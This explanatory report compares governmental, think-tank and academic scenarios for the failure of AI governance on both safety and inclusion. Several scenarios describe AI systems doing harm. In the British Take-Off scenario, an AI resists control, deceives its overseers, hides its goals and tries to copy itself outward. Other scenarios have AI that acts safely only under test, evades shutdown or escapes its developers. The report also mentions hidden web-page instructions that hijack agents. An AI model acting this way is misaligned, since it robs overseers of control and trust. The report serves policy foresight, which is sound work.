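# Worst-case scenarios for global AI governance: when neither safety nor inclusion is achieved

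## The worst-case scenario and its two dimensions

Global AI governance is the set of treaties, laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Some of it is binding, like the European Union's AI Act, but much of it consists of declarations by governments and promises by companies. It has two broad aims. The first is safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI and holding someone accountable when harm occurs. The second is inclusion, which means letting countries and people everywhere use AI, build it and help write its rules. The worst-case scenario is a future in which governance achieves neither aim.

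The pairing of safety and inclusion comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income democracies. In October 2024 it asked senior officials to think through four scenarios for global AI governance. In the bleakest, neither aim is achieved. A scenario is a reasoned description of one possible future, which planners can use to test their plans without believing it will happen.

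### The OECD meeting of October 2024

The OECD's Global Strategy Group brings together senior officials from member governments once a year. It helps prepare the organisation's annual ministerial meeting and considers longer-term issues, according to the Boston Global Forum, a think tank. On 15 and 16 October 2024, the group, co-chaired by Canada and Greece, discussed the future of global AI governance, with a focus on emerging and developing economies.

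The OECD split the meeting into two parts. Outsiders took part in the first, on global AI governance: countries in the process of joining the OECD, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that joined forces with the OECD in 2024), other non-member countries, and the two bodies that represent business and trade unions at the OECD. In the second part, OECD members discussed the consequences for the organisation itself.

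Both discussions drew on the same set of scenarios. The OECD derived them by crossing two dimensions from the main strands of the global policy debate, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". Each dimension has a good end and a bad end, which gives four combinations.

| | Inclusion | No inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Ideal: trustworthy, human-centric AI that benefits all | Suboptimal: governance puts safety first, at the expense of inclusion |
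| No safety | Suboptimal: governance puts inclusion first, at the expense of safety | Worst case: governance achieves neither |

All four scenarios covered two themes. The first was how AI innovation would affect sustainable development, the environment, productivity, work and social cohesion. The second was competitive markets and the shifting global balance of power. The worst case therefore also had an economic and a geopolitical side, but the OECD has not published what it wrote about either.

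The OECD has published very little about the worst case. The public description is a single sentence about "a system where neither of these dimensions is achieved", with no date or chain of events. The talks took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule explains why no speakers are named but not why the scenarios are missing, since it protects people and not documents, and the OECD did publish the three scenarios from an earlier exercise, *Global Scenarios 2035*. As of December 2026, no full narrative of the four AI scenarios appears to be public. The OECD's page on its AI futures work lists summaries of expert meetings but nothing from the Global Strategy Group. *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics* (Kierzenkowski, 2026), a set of slides by the OECD's senior counsellor for strategic foresight, gives the themes of the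 scenarios for the group's 2023 meeting but no text from the 2024 scenarios.

The best available clue comes from earlier work by the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had more than 65 members by mid-2024. According to the OECD's summary of a November 2024 session, Michael Schönstein, one of the group's co-chairs, said its scenarios were "a key input" to the October meeting. An earlier summary, of the experts' September 2023 meeting (OECD, 2024), contains a table of desirable and undesirable futures that Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's foresight unit drew from a survey of members. Hobbs said the table would be used to develop scenarios.

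Hobbs presented six undesirable futures. Four concern safety: nobody governs high-risk models and applications, the technical tools for safe and ethical AI are missing, malicious actors frequently misuse AI, and international competition drives a race to the bottom that also prevents collaboration on shared rules. The other two concern inclusion: the benefits go to a select few, and AI concentrates power in harmful ways. Together they make a plausible sketch of the worst case. But Hobbs presented them for a different exercise in November 2023, thirteen months before the Global Strategy Group met, and there is no public record of which ones were included in the final text.

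### How to recognise a failure

The OECD's single sentence is not detailed enough to check against events. Judging whether the world is moving toward the worst case requires breaking each dimension into parts whose failure can be observed.

Safety has two parts. The OECD AI Principles, a 2019 intergovernmental standard set out in the OECD's *Steering AI's Future*, separate them: robustness, security and safety form one principle and accountability another. The separation is useful because each can fail without the other. A country may have a serious AI accident but then investigate it, compensate the victims and change its rules. Another may have had no accident yet but lack an authority that could respond to one.

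Prevention fails when the people who build or run an AI system cannot keep it from doing serious damage, or do not try. In a small case from 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US capital markets. Görgen (2026) recounts the episode in a critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Other agents have escaped from the environments in which developers were testing them, and the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post from December 2026, attributes a sharper debate about risk to such escapes. These incidents are failures of prevention at particular companies and fall well short of showing that prevention has failed worldwide.

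Accountability fails when no one with authority can find out what happened, establish who was responsible and impose a consequence. At the September 2023 meeting, one expert said a government needs four things to be able to regulate AI: money and technical skill, the legal power to impose penalties, political support at home, and enough cooperation from other countries that the activity does not move abroad. Without the power to penalise, accountability depends on goodwill, as it did under the "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Görgen, the document recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the task of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. Two years earlier, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence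 risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) had included clearer liability rules among its ten policy priorities.

Inclusion has three parts: use, capacity and voice.

The most familiar form of inclusion is being able to use AI. People can use it if it is available where they live, affordable, and works for their purposes. The OECD gives better harvests in emerging and developing economies as an example of what AI could bring. But farmers there cannot use tools that raise yields if the tools run only in languages they do not speak or need an internet connection their villages lack.

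Capacity is the ability to build or adapt AI, and it depends heavily on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. In the OECD's (2024) summary of a June 2024 expert group meeting, one member pointed out that some regions have tremendous compute resources while others have practically none. A region with none already lacks capacity, even if many of its people use a chatbot made elsewhere. Experts at the meeting added that whoever controls access to compute gains outsized influence over the technology's direction.

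Voice means having a part in making the rules. It fails when a government or a population has to live with decisions about AI that it had no chance to shape. The White House commitment falls short on voice as well as accountability. The companies that signed it have products in use around the world, but the US government was the only government to sign, while governments in the Global South, in Görgen's phrase, "watch from the sidelines".

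A country can easily have one part of inclusion and lack the others. For example, cheap access to foreign models lets its citizens use AI but doesn't give them capacity or voice. Whether such a country counts as included is a matter of judgement, and the OECD's public text contains no rule for deciding. The strictest reading of the worst case would require all five parts to fail. Under a more practical reading, a dimension is lost when its failures are serious and widespread and nobody can correct them.

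### Neglect, failure and reversal

The OECD defines the two suboptimal scenarios by what governance prioritises, but the ideal and worst-case scenarios by their results. In its description of the method, the governance system "can prioritise these dimensions to varying degrees", and in each suboptimal scenario it prioritises one dimension at the other's expense.

Governments' priorities can differ from the results. Governments may put safety first in every communiqué and still fail to stop a disaster, and people may benefit from AI without any government having aimed at it. For example, when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, people in countries with no AI policy gain something they can use. Sorting the possible futures by official declarations would therefore fill the four boxes differently from sorting them by harms and measured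 access. The worst case has to be defined by results, because that is what "achieved" refers to. A world may therefore start in one of the suboptimal boxes and end in the worst one, because putting safety first at the expense of inclusion does not guarantee safety.

Defining the scenario by its results also leaves out how it came about. Nobody may have tried to achieve safety or inclusion, governments may have tried and failed, or they may have succeeded for a time and then lost those gains.

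Pure neglect already looks unlikely. In October 2023 the United Nations formed an AI Advisory Body to recommend forms of international governance, and the body produced *Governing AI for Humanity*. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes a rapidly expanding but increasingly fragmented field of rules and initiatives. Governments could still neglect one dimension by working hard on safety and treating inclusion as an afterthought, or the reverse.

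*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, better fits the case of failed attempts. It concludes that rapid progress towards global, inclusive and effective governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. This is a political judgement, and a crisis might equally well push governments into hasty national measures. But if the judgement is right, the world could spend years close to the worst case despite continuous diplomatic effort.

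Examples of reversal would be a legislature repealing an AI law, a government closing the institute that tested new models, or a company withdrawing a free service that schools in poorer countries had come to rely on. Neglect, failure and reversal call for different remedies, and an observer would have to watch for different signs of each. A growing number of AI laws is good evidence against neglect but almost none against failure, since failed efforts also leave laws behind.

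### What a two-by-two matrix can do, and where it misleads

According to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, its foresight unit builds scenarios with officials and experts to find the crucial uncertainties behind a change and work out recommendations, and runs separate forecasting exercises to estimate how probable particular developments are. In *Global Scenarios 2035*, the OECD compares using scenarios to rehearsing, and concedes that its three scenarios cover only a fraction of the possible futures. In the method Kierzenkowski presents, officials challenge their assumptions, write scenarios, stress-test their strategies in each one and then draw up a plan.

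Under the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, developers of advanced AI can voluntarily report on how they manage risk. In the ideal scenario it works well, because developers have reasons to be open and regulators have the staff to read the reports. In the worst case, the developers with the most to hide don't take part, and the governments most exposed to the risk cannot check the reports that do arrive. A planner who compares the two scenarios learns that the framework needs additional support, such as a legal duty to report. This lesson holds whether or not the worst case is likely, so a scenario can be useful without a probability attached.

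A two-by-two matrix is the simplest way to produce a set of scenarios. The planner chooses two major uncertainties, reduces each to two outcomes, and writes a story for every combination. The resulting futures are clearly different and easy to remember, and people have to consider a combination they would prefer to skip. The drawback is that the method simplifies a good deal.

The grid treats the two dimensions as independent, and its equal-sized boxes can lead a reader to think that the four futures are about equally likely. But the probability of the worst case depends heavily on how the two failures are related. Suppose, hypothetically, that safety has a 40% chance of failing and inclusion a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If everything that makes safety fail also makes inclusion fail, it is 40%. If governments always manage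 to save one by sacrificing the other, it is zero.

The OECD's text tends to suggest a trade-off between safety and inclusion, since each suboptimal scenario achieves one by sacrificing the other. On that view the worst case is puzzling, because a world that gives up safety should gain at least some inclusion in return. Something must undermine both at once. The grid cannot show whether such common causes exist, so answering that question requires models and evidence.

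The four boxes also hide differences of degree. A world that narrowly misses on both safety and inclusion lands in the same box as one in which both have collapsed, and a small improvement can move a world into a different box without changing much for anyone living in it. The OECD's experts met a similar problem in September 2023 with another four-part chart that sorted policy issues by importance and by how far governments could act on them. In its summary, the OECD warns that an issue's place in a quadrant can conceal wide disagreement among the people who rated it. The OECD later softened the label of the lowest quadrant from "not worth it" to "not high priority".

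The scenarios also hide differences between countries. One expert at that meeting observed that the same scenario would play out differently depending on a country's politics, geography and economy, and participants in November 2024 again asked for attention to the differences between developed and developing countries. The problem is worse for inclusion than for safety. Some AI harms, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, may cross borders and reach countries with careful regulators as well as those with none, so it makes some sense to ask whether the world as a whole is safe. Inclusion concerns who has access, capacity and a voice. If thirty countries have all three while the rest have none, people in those thirty may believe they live in the "safety first" scenario, or even in the ideal one.

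Finally, a matrix tends to leave out factors that are not on its axes. One is the speed of AI progress, which experts in the group thought important because gradual change gives institutions more time to respond. The OECD calls its approach "guided by, but not limited to" the matrix, so its unpublished narratives may have covered speed. Other planners do not use a matrix. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios. Six uncertainties allow 64 combinations even with only two outcomes each, so GO-Science used research and expert judgement to select the five. The resulting scenarios are richer, but readers have to trust the selection.

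The worst case does not require superintelligence or a single catastrophe, although its place at the extreme of a grid can encourage extreme scenarios. It could also arise in the "mediocre futures" that one member of the OECD group proposed as an alternative in June 2024, in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically and most other things stay as they are. Recurring harm for which nobody is held accountable would be enough, if most countries also rented their AI from a few companies on terms they had no part in setting.

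## Scenarios written by and for governments

The OECD has not published its own narrative of the worst case, but officials elsewhere have written full scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has done so twice. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security, and OECD staff returned to AI scenarios in 2026. All four exercises look ahead to 2030. None was designed to describe a world that loses both safety and inclusion, so readers have to look for the nearest equivalent in each set.

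### How officials chose their futures

Britain's Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that the country hosted that November. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), its officials consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. They grouped 27 uncertainties into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who gets access, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Combining two extremes for each gave 32 possible scenarios. The team discarded those it found implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most varied and interesting.

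GO-Science assumed no new action by the British government, so that policymakers could test their own ideas against the scenarios. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts believed that good outcomes would require government intervention. Something goes wrong in all five scenarios because of these two choices, so the scenarios do not show that the experts expected things to go badly.

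GO-Science replaced the set in June 2026, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and its technology ministry. It kept the method and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Officials from 13 departments and agencies contributed to the workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. The new scenarios are:

- Slow Burn: progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
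- Open Frontier: progress slows, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and misuse spreads.
- Augmented Growth: AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks, most people keep their jobs, and allied countries agree on safety standards.
- Transformation Economy: AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels.
- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system works against human control.

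The Canadian exercise was much smaller. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for a day. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes the futures they discussed. The organisers started with 30 combinations of five rates of progress, AI that people can or cannot control, and many, two or one developers at the frontier. They picked five, favouring extreme cases that governments had neglected. In AI Stall, progress more or less stops. In Precarious Precipice, it continues without reaching human ability in every area. The other three involve superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In Hypercompetition rival powers control it, in Hyperpower a single actor does,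 and in Rogue ASI nobody does.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), an OECD working paper from February, gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. It draws on a literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods and extrapolation of past trends. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine outside experts, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures and delegations from nine countries, including Brazil and India.

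### Access and safety in the two British sets

The OECD's 2024 grid suggested a trade-off between safety and inclusion, and the British scenarios of 2023 contain a similar but much stronger one. GO-Science scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and the table pairs each 2023 scenario with its successor.

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | 2026 scenario | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
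| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Slow Burn | 3 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | Open Frontier | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | Take-Off | 2 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 5 |

In the 2023 set, every scenario with open access scored 1 or 2 for safety, and every scenario with controlled access scored 4 or 5. The correlation between access and safety scores is −0.94 in that set and −0.18 in the 2026 set. Because each set contains just five hand-picked scenarios, these figures show how the writers thought, not how access and safety are related in the world.

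The experts at the 2023 workshops came close to describing a double failure. They judged that highly capable AI would fit best with controlled access, weaker safety and less international cooperation. Big companies would hold the systems, regulation would lag behind, and an arms race might follow. No such combination was among the final five scenarios, so it must have failed the coherence test or lost the vote. A similar scenario, Global Dissonance, appears only as a "wildcard", a shock that the Government Office for Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In it, states compete for chips and supply chains, malicious use grows, and everyone disregards safety to build capability.

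Among the full scenarios of 2023, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge comes closest to this worst case, despite its safety score of 4. A large company launches a system that seems able to do almost anything. It passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or only behaves safely when it detects a test. Businesses and households already depend on it, so pausing it would be very hard. By 2030 it has done no great harm and most people can afford to use it, but they have no say over it because one company holds the power. Testing fails first, then governments, which let dependence grow before anyone could verify that the system was safe.

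In 2026 GO-Science merged Knife's Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario in which powerful open models lead to cyberattacks and accidents. The merged scenario, Take-Off, combines the closed ownership of Knife's Edge with the low safety score of Unpredictable Advanced AI. The British set therefore includes a failure of both safety and inclusion partly because GO-Science merged the two scenarios.

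### What events overtook

AI capability changed fastest. In AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario with the slowest progress, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning, and only a few organisations use semi-autonomous agents. GO-Science now cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of how long a person would need to do software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. That time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even in Slow Burn, the mildest of the new scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

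In 2023, officials expected that if an open model took the lead, the big AI companies would quickly catch up. Closed models still lead, but open-weight models now match them about three months later, and China has become the leader in open-weight AI. GO-Science therefore raised the access score for its slow-progress future from 1 to 3, although a comparison table in its annex lists it as 2.

Hopes for cooperation have fallen, and the top score on the cooperation scale, 5, now describes a worse world than it did before. The 2023 text pointed to the declaration that 28 countries endorsed at the British summit. The 2026 text records that Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 summit, and that American policy has shifted from safety towards growth. In 2023 a score of 5 meant that countries shared resources and aligned their regulations in a less violent world,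 whereas in 2026 it means that they agree on standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

The 2026 list of uncertainties omits some topics from the 2023 list. "Safety" became "security", which covers misbehaving systems, loss of control and malicious use, but not bias or the question of whose values AI reflects. The 2026 list also leaves out public involvement in shaping how AI is used. GO-Science asked 32 members of the public to discuss the first set of scenarios. They put safety above everything else and expected job losses to hit some groups much harder than others. The second set drew on officials and experts.

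### Take-Off, step by step

Take-Off is the only scenario in either British set that scores below 3 on both access and safety. GO-Science describes the world of 2030 but gives few dates for the events leading up to it, so part of the sequence is inferred.

AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, and from 2029 the best of them outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States leads, with China close behind, and each fears that even a small gap could leave it defenceless against cyberattack. The leading system acquired the goal of resisting human control during training, and its operators have not noticed. Because of the race, people dismiss safety concerns and give the system control over critical infrastructure. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But the system is skilled at deception, so incidents look isolated and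 the fixes appear to work. Managers still sign off on important decisions, though they rarely understand what they are approving.

Access to AI narrows over the same period. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with the government, and China nationalises its AI sector. The US government gets each new system first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. To prevent theft and misuse, notable developers stop releasing open-weight models.

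This last step helps explain how safety and inclusion can fail together. Closing the models sacrifices inclusion for the sake of safety, but it only protects against outsiders. In Take-Off, the main danger comes from the AI itself, which insiders have already put in charge of critical systems. The rest of the world therefore loses access to the models without becoming safer.

Workers are the first to suffer. Unemployment rises above recession levels and only half of the workers replaced find new jobs, while the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom and owners of assets take most of the gains. The worst harm has not yet happened by 2030, but GO-Science's outlook to 2040 raises the possibility that AI systems disrupt national infrastructure or, in the most extreme case, threaten human existence. Diplomacy is the first safeguard to fail in this scenario, since no agreement slows the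 race. The developers' tests then miss the system's hidden goals, and finally the people overseeing it ignore the warnings they receive.

Even so, inclusion does not fail completely. The public can still use AI, buying models about six months behind the frontier for far less than a human worker costs, but most countries lose capacity and voice. GO-Science notes that middle powers, including Britain, have lost much of their influence, but it does not discuss the consequences for poorer countries. It treats their citizens as part of "the public" without considering whether they have the electricity, internet connections or money to use these models.

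Dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and shared standards among allies in Augmented Growth, but they lead to nothing in Take-Off because nobody recognises them as dangerous. Chatham House's hope that a crisis might make stronger governance politically possible therefore depends on somebody being able to identify the crisis.

### Countries that fall behind

The Canadian report discusses gaps between countries in more depth. Its most dangerous future is Rogue ASI, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence threatens all of humanity. Because everyone loses control in that future, it offers little insight into who is included. Precarious Precipice is the more informative match, even though Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that its AI is mostly controllable and that economic growth is very high.

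In that scenario, AI keeps improving at the pace of 2022 to 2026. Most states and even large companies have their own language models. They differ in how fast they can adopt AI, which depends mainly on computing power, talent and motivation. Fast adopters overtake the others in living standards and in military and geopolitical power. Everyone feels pressure to hurry, and in some countries the hasty use of unreliable systems in critical infrastructure has caused local catastrophes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also warn of sudden military advantages, such as a way to find mobile nuclear missiles, which could undermine deterrence and make war between great powers more likely.

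In these scenarios, exclusion can itself lead to danger. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to install AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. It also cannot safely slow down alone, because its competitors may not slow down. The first failure is therefore the lack of an international agreement on limits. National authorities then let unreliable systems into essential services. This harms the people who depend on those services, as well as workers in the occupations most exposed to automation.

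Countries short of chips, energy, capital or skills are shut out of most of the gains. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend measures against such disparities, but their stated purpose is to prevent destabilisation and conflict. If inclusion is a means to security, a poor country that threatens nobody would have a weak claim to help. They do not examine what part such countries would play in setting limits on AI. They consider cooperation most important among the governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, above all the United States and China. If those governments refuse, they say, others should lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

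Other scenarios barely address the question. AI Stall describes AI as "affordable to everyone with a mobile device and internet connection", which leaves out people who have neither, and their access is most in doubt. The 2023 British set gives even less detail. It estimates AI adoption for the United Kingdom and for a single category called "Rest of world", which scores higher than Britain in Knife's Edge. Because that category averages nearly all of humanity, it cannot show whether any particular country is excluded.

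GO-Science gives the Open Frontier scenario 5 out of 5 for access because many companies compete, prices are low and capable models are free to download. Yet in most regions outside the United States and Europe, Chinese systems are the default and China sets the standards in practice. Countries there can use AI and perhaps have some capacity of their own, but they have little say in how it is governed. The scenario scores only 2 for safety because criminals and states launch frequent cyberattacks, and rogue AI systems have at times gathered resources and evaded shutdown. By the OECD's broader idea of inclusion, Open Frontier could be nearer to the worst case than its scores suggest.

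### How the speed of progress changes the worst case

Hobbs and colleagues vary how capable AI becomes and leave open who governs it and how well. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but makes frequent errors and needs a lot of human support. If progress slows, AI can handle well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only high-level direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of these futures. Their analysis stops in October 2025, and AI has advanced since then, so a stall would now begin from a higher level.

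A worst case can be built on either extreme, but the two would look very different. In a stalled world, harm would build slowly through ordinary failures. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI systems reason much less well in languages with little training data, and that hallucinations, or confident false statements, still make them unreliable. Suppose a health ministry with few specialists buys a medical chatbot that works well in English but badly in the language of most patients. Few staff can catch its errors, and patients have no practical way to complain. If this happened across many countries and services, both safety and inclusion would fail without any single catastrophe. The institutions at fault would be familiar ones, such as purchasing departments, regulators and courts, and they would have years to correct their mistakes.

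A stalled world might not be this unsafe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume in AI Stall that reliability improves greatly, because customers reward it and companies compete to provide it. The main remaining danger is then deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and cheap autonomous weapons. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the errors persist. The two assumptions require different policies, and the scenarios cannot show which is right.

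Under acceleration, the worst case would come quickly and might be irreversible. Whoever leads could use AI to build better AI, so a country that started late might never catch up. In Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that anyone who controls superintelligence is effectively all-powerful over anyone who does not. On that assumption, exclusion would be dangerous even if the technology worked exactly as its owners intended. Regulators in other countries would have little time to act, and the outcome would depend mainly on a handful of developers, the governments with authority over them, and any agreement between those governments.

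Accountability is a problem at the intermediate speeds of progress. If progress continues at its recent pace, an AI agent could spend weeks dealing with customers, suppliers and officials on its user's behalf. If it harms someone in another country, that person may struggle to establish whether the user, the company that sold the agent or the model's developer is responsible. Unlike rich countries, many others cannot afford the investigators and lawyers needed to find out.

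### Coherence, probability and sponsorship

Official scenarios are good at connecting events. Take-Off gives a believable account of how intelligent people could ignore a series of warnings, and Precarious Precipice links unequal access to reckless adoption. They also expose assumptions that officials might otherwise overlook, such as that accidents will be noticed or that closing models makes them safe. An official can use them to check whether a plan for reporting AI incidents would still work if the system hid its own misbehaviour.

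These scenarios do not include probability estimates. GO-Science places likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report, and Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely and human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely", but give no numerical estimates. They still include controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level or superintelligent AI within five years would justify preparation, but they use that figure only as an illustration.

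Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario requires six events, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). The final outcome can be more likely than that, because other sequences may also lead to it.

The exercises also confirm one another less than their number suggests, because several of the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs drew up the table of undesirable futures for the OECD's expert group, drafted the OECD's 2026 paper, and is among the outside experts for the new British set. Duncan Cass-Beggs previously led strategic foresight at the OECD. The British and OECD texts use the same words to describe the robots in their fastest futures. If all the exercises contain an AI race, that may reflect a shared network of experts as well as the strength of the evidence.

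Sponsorship visibly affects what these scenarios cover. Transformation Economy had a British sponsor interested in Britain, so it concentrates on profits that flow overseas and gives much less space to countries that had few AI profits to lose. A workshop full of security officials treats inequality as a source of conflict. The OECD paper focuses on capability and so avoids identifying which member government failed, whether or not that was the reason for the focus.

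The change between the two British sets is harder to interpret. The first was written for a safety summit and excluded benign futures. The second appeared when the government was looking to AI for growth, and GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom, to give what it called a more balanced picture. Balance was a reasonable aim after a set with no good outcomes, and the second set also includes Take-Off, which is darker than anything in the first, so the government did not suppress bad news. But both sets exclude policy intervention by the British government, which paid for them, so none of the scenarios can show a British policy making matters worse.

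## Scenarios from think tanks and academics, and strategy games

Officials were involved in all the scenarios described so far. Think tanks and academics are freer to write about regulators who give in to a company, or a war that a democracy helps to start. Some have also created strategy games about the future, in which people play presidents and chief executives and their decisions shape the plot.

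### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its futures

The most detailed of these scenarios come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, follow five paths as far as 2032 and give each of them two endings:

- Plateau: progress stalls, and cheap models that run on ordinary devices spread.
- Big AI: a few American companies dominate the market.
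- Diplomacy: an AI system escapes its developer's control, and the shock pushes governments to cooperate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China run rival state-backed projects.
- Take-off: AI systems take over their own development.

The team chose them using morphological analysis, the method of combining and discarding that GO-Science applied to its uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations explains that the team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, kept nine that seemed to vary independently, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold or whether the United States leads China by less than a year. These questions allow 512 combinations (2⁹). The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

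Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts; the team excluded people who worked for AI companies. The comments changed at least one part of the plot. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that the rivalry would lead to open conflict, and the team added a second ending, a tense peace, in response to the feedback. The experts included Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Hobbs and Docherty, so the Brussels scenarios are not independent of the Canadian and OECD ones. Like the government teams, the Centre for Future Generations assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

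Some of the combinations the team discarded matter a great deal for the worst case. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such futures unlikely. Access and safety conflict in these scenarios partly because the team removed the cases where they might not. The team also ruled out a state-backed arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat slower progress as a security priority. That excludes a less dramatic version of the worst case, in which states cut corners to win a race over mediocre technology.

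None of the published factors concerns what poorer countries can use or build. The closest are the availability of open-weight models, which the team included because of the risk of misuse, and whether a billion people use AI every week, which it set aside because it saw this as a consequence of other factors. The team's definition of a multilateral safety agreement requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, so an agreement could qualify without most of the world's governments. An analyst interested in inclusion has to infer it from the plots.

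### Big AI

In Big AI, AI agents can carry out long projects but still need human supervision. Training them costs billions, and American companies control the chips, the cloud services and the devices people use to reach AI. OmniAI, a fictional company known for giving its models away, closes its best ones under pressure from investors. Deepfakes of the president made with open-weight models then give the White House a reason to restrict such models altogether.

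The darker ending, Silicon Blackmail, has two versions. In the one by Özcan and colleagues, the EU tries to tighten its data protection rules in late 2027. The three dominant companies jointly warn that they may have to offer Europeans a worse service or leave. European businesses predict the loss of millions of jobs, and after months of talks the EU weakens its plans. The companies then use the same threat against American states that want to test hiring and lending software for bias. By 2029 people still vote and the press is still free, but politicians consider what the companies will tolerate when they write laws.

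In *The future of AI*, on the Centre for Future Generations' website, a US executive order bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models, and the United States claims the right to enforce it abroad. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and heavier penalties. Two American companies suspend their European business, and the remaining three hint that they may follow. This time the Commission refuses to yield, and within weeks the companies begin pausing their services.

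Inclusion fails in both versions. Europe either gives in and loses its say in the rules, or stands firm and loses the AI services. It cannot keep both because it has no comparable AI of its own. In the brighter ending on the website, The Agent Economy, a European company does train a competitive model, so the same threats have much less force, and one American company leaves while four stay. In these stories, a region can defend its say in the rules only if it has its own AI capacity. If that is true of the EU, it would be even more true of a country with a small market and no data centres.

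In Silicon Blackmail, safety fails less visibly, without a disaster. Attackers hide instructions in web pages that make AI agents leak information. Nobody finds a real fix, so companies make do with smaller models that monitor the larger ones. Prevention mostly works, but accountability fails, at least when Europe gives in, because fines and antitrust cases lose their force against companies whose services the government needs every day. The scenario comes close to the worst case on the practical reading.

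Özcan and colleagues call the American companies' threat to leave Europe partly genuine, since separate European versions would be expensive. But a company that left would give up one of the world's richest markets and let competitors take its customers. The scenario reduces this risk by assuming that Chinese companies are more than a year behind and that open-weight models have been pushed aside. In fact, Chinese open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. A European business that lost its American supplier in late 2026 would have alternatives, although it might then depend on a Chinese supplier.

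### Arms Race

In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments come to believe that AI will decide future wars. In 2026 the US president brings the three leading AI companies into a secret project known to only 200 trusted people. China finds out, merges its own companies into a state consortium and stops them publishing model weights. In 2027 Chinese spies, helped by an insider, steal the weights of several American models, and by June China has caught up. The United States tightens its sanctions on chipmaking equipment. In February 2028 it launches a cyberattack that cuts much of the power to China's main AI site. By then neither country has a plan for controlling AI that improves itself.

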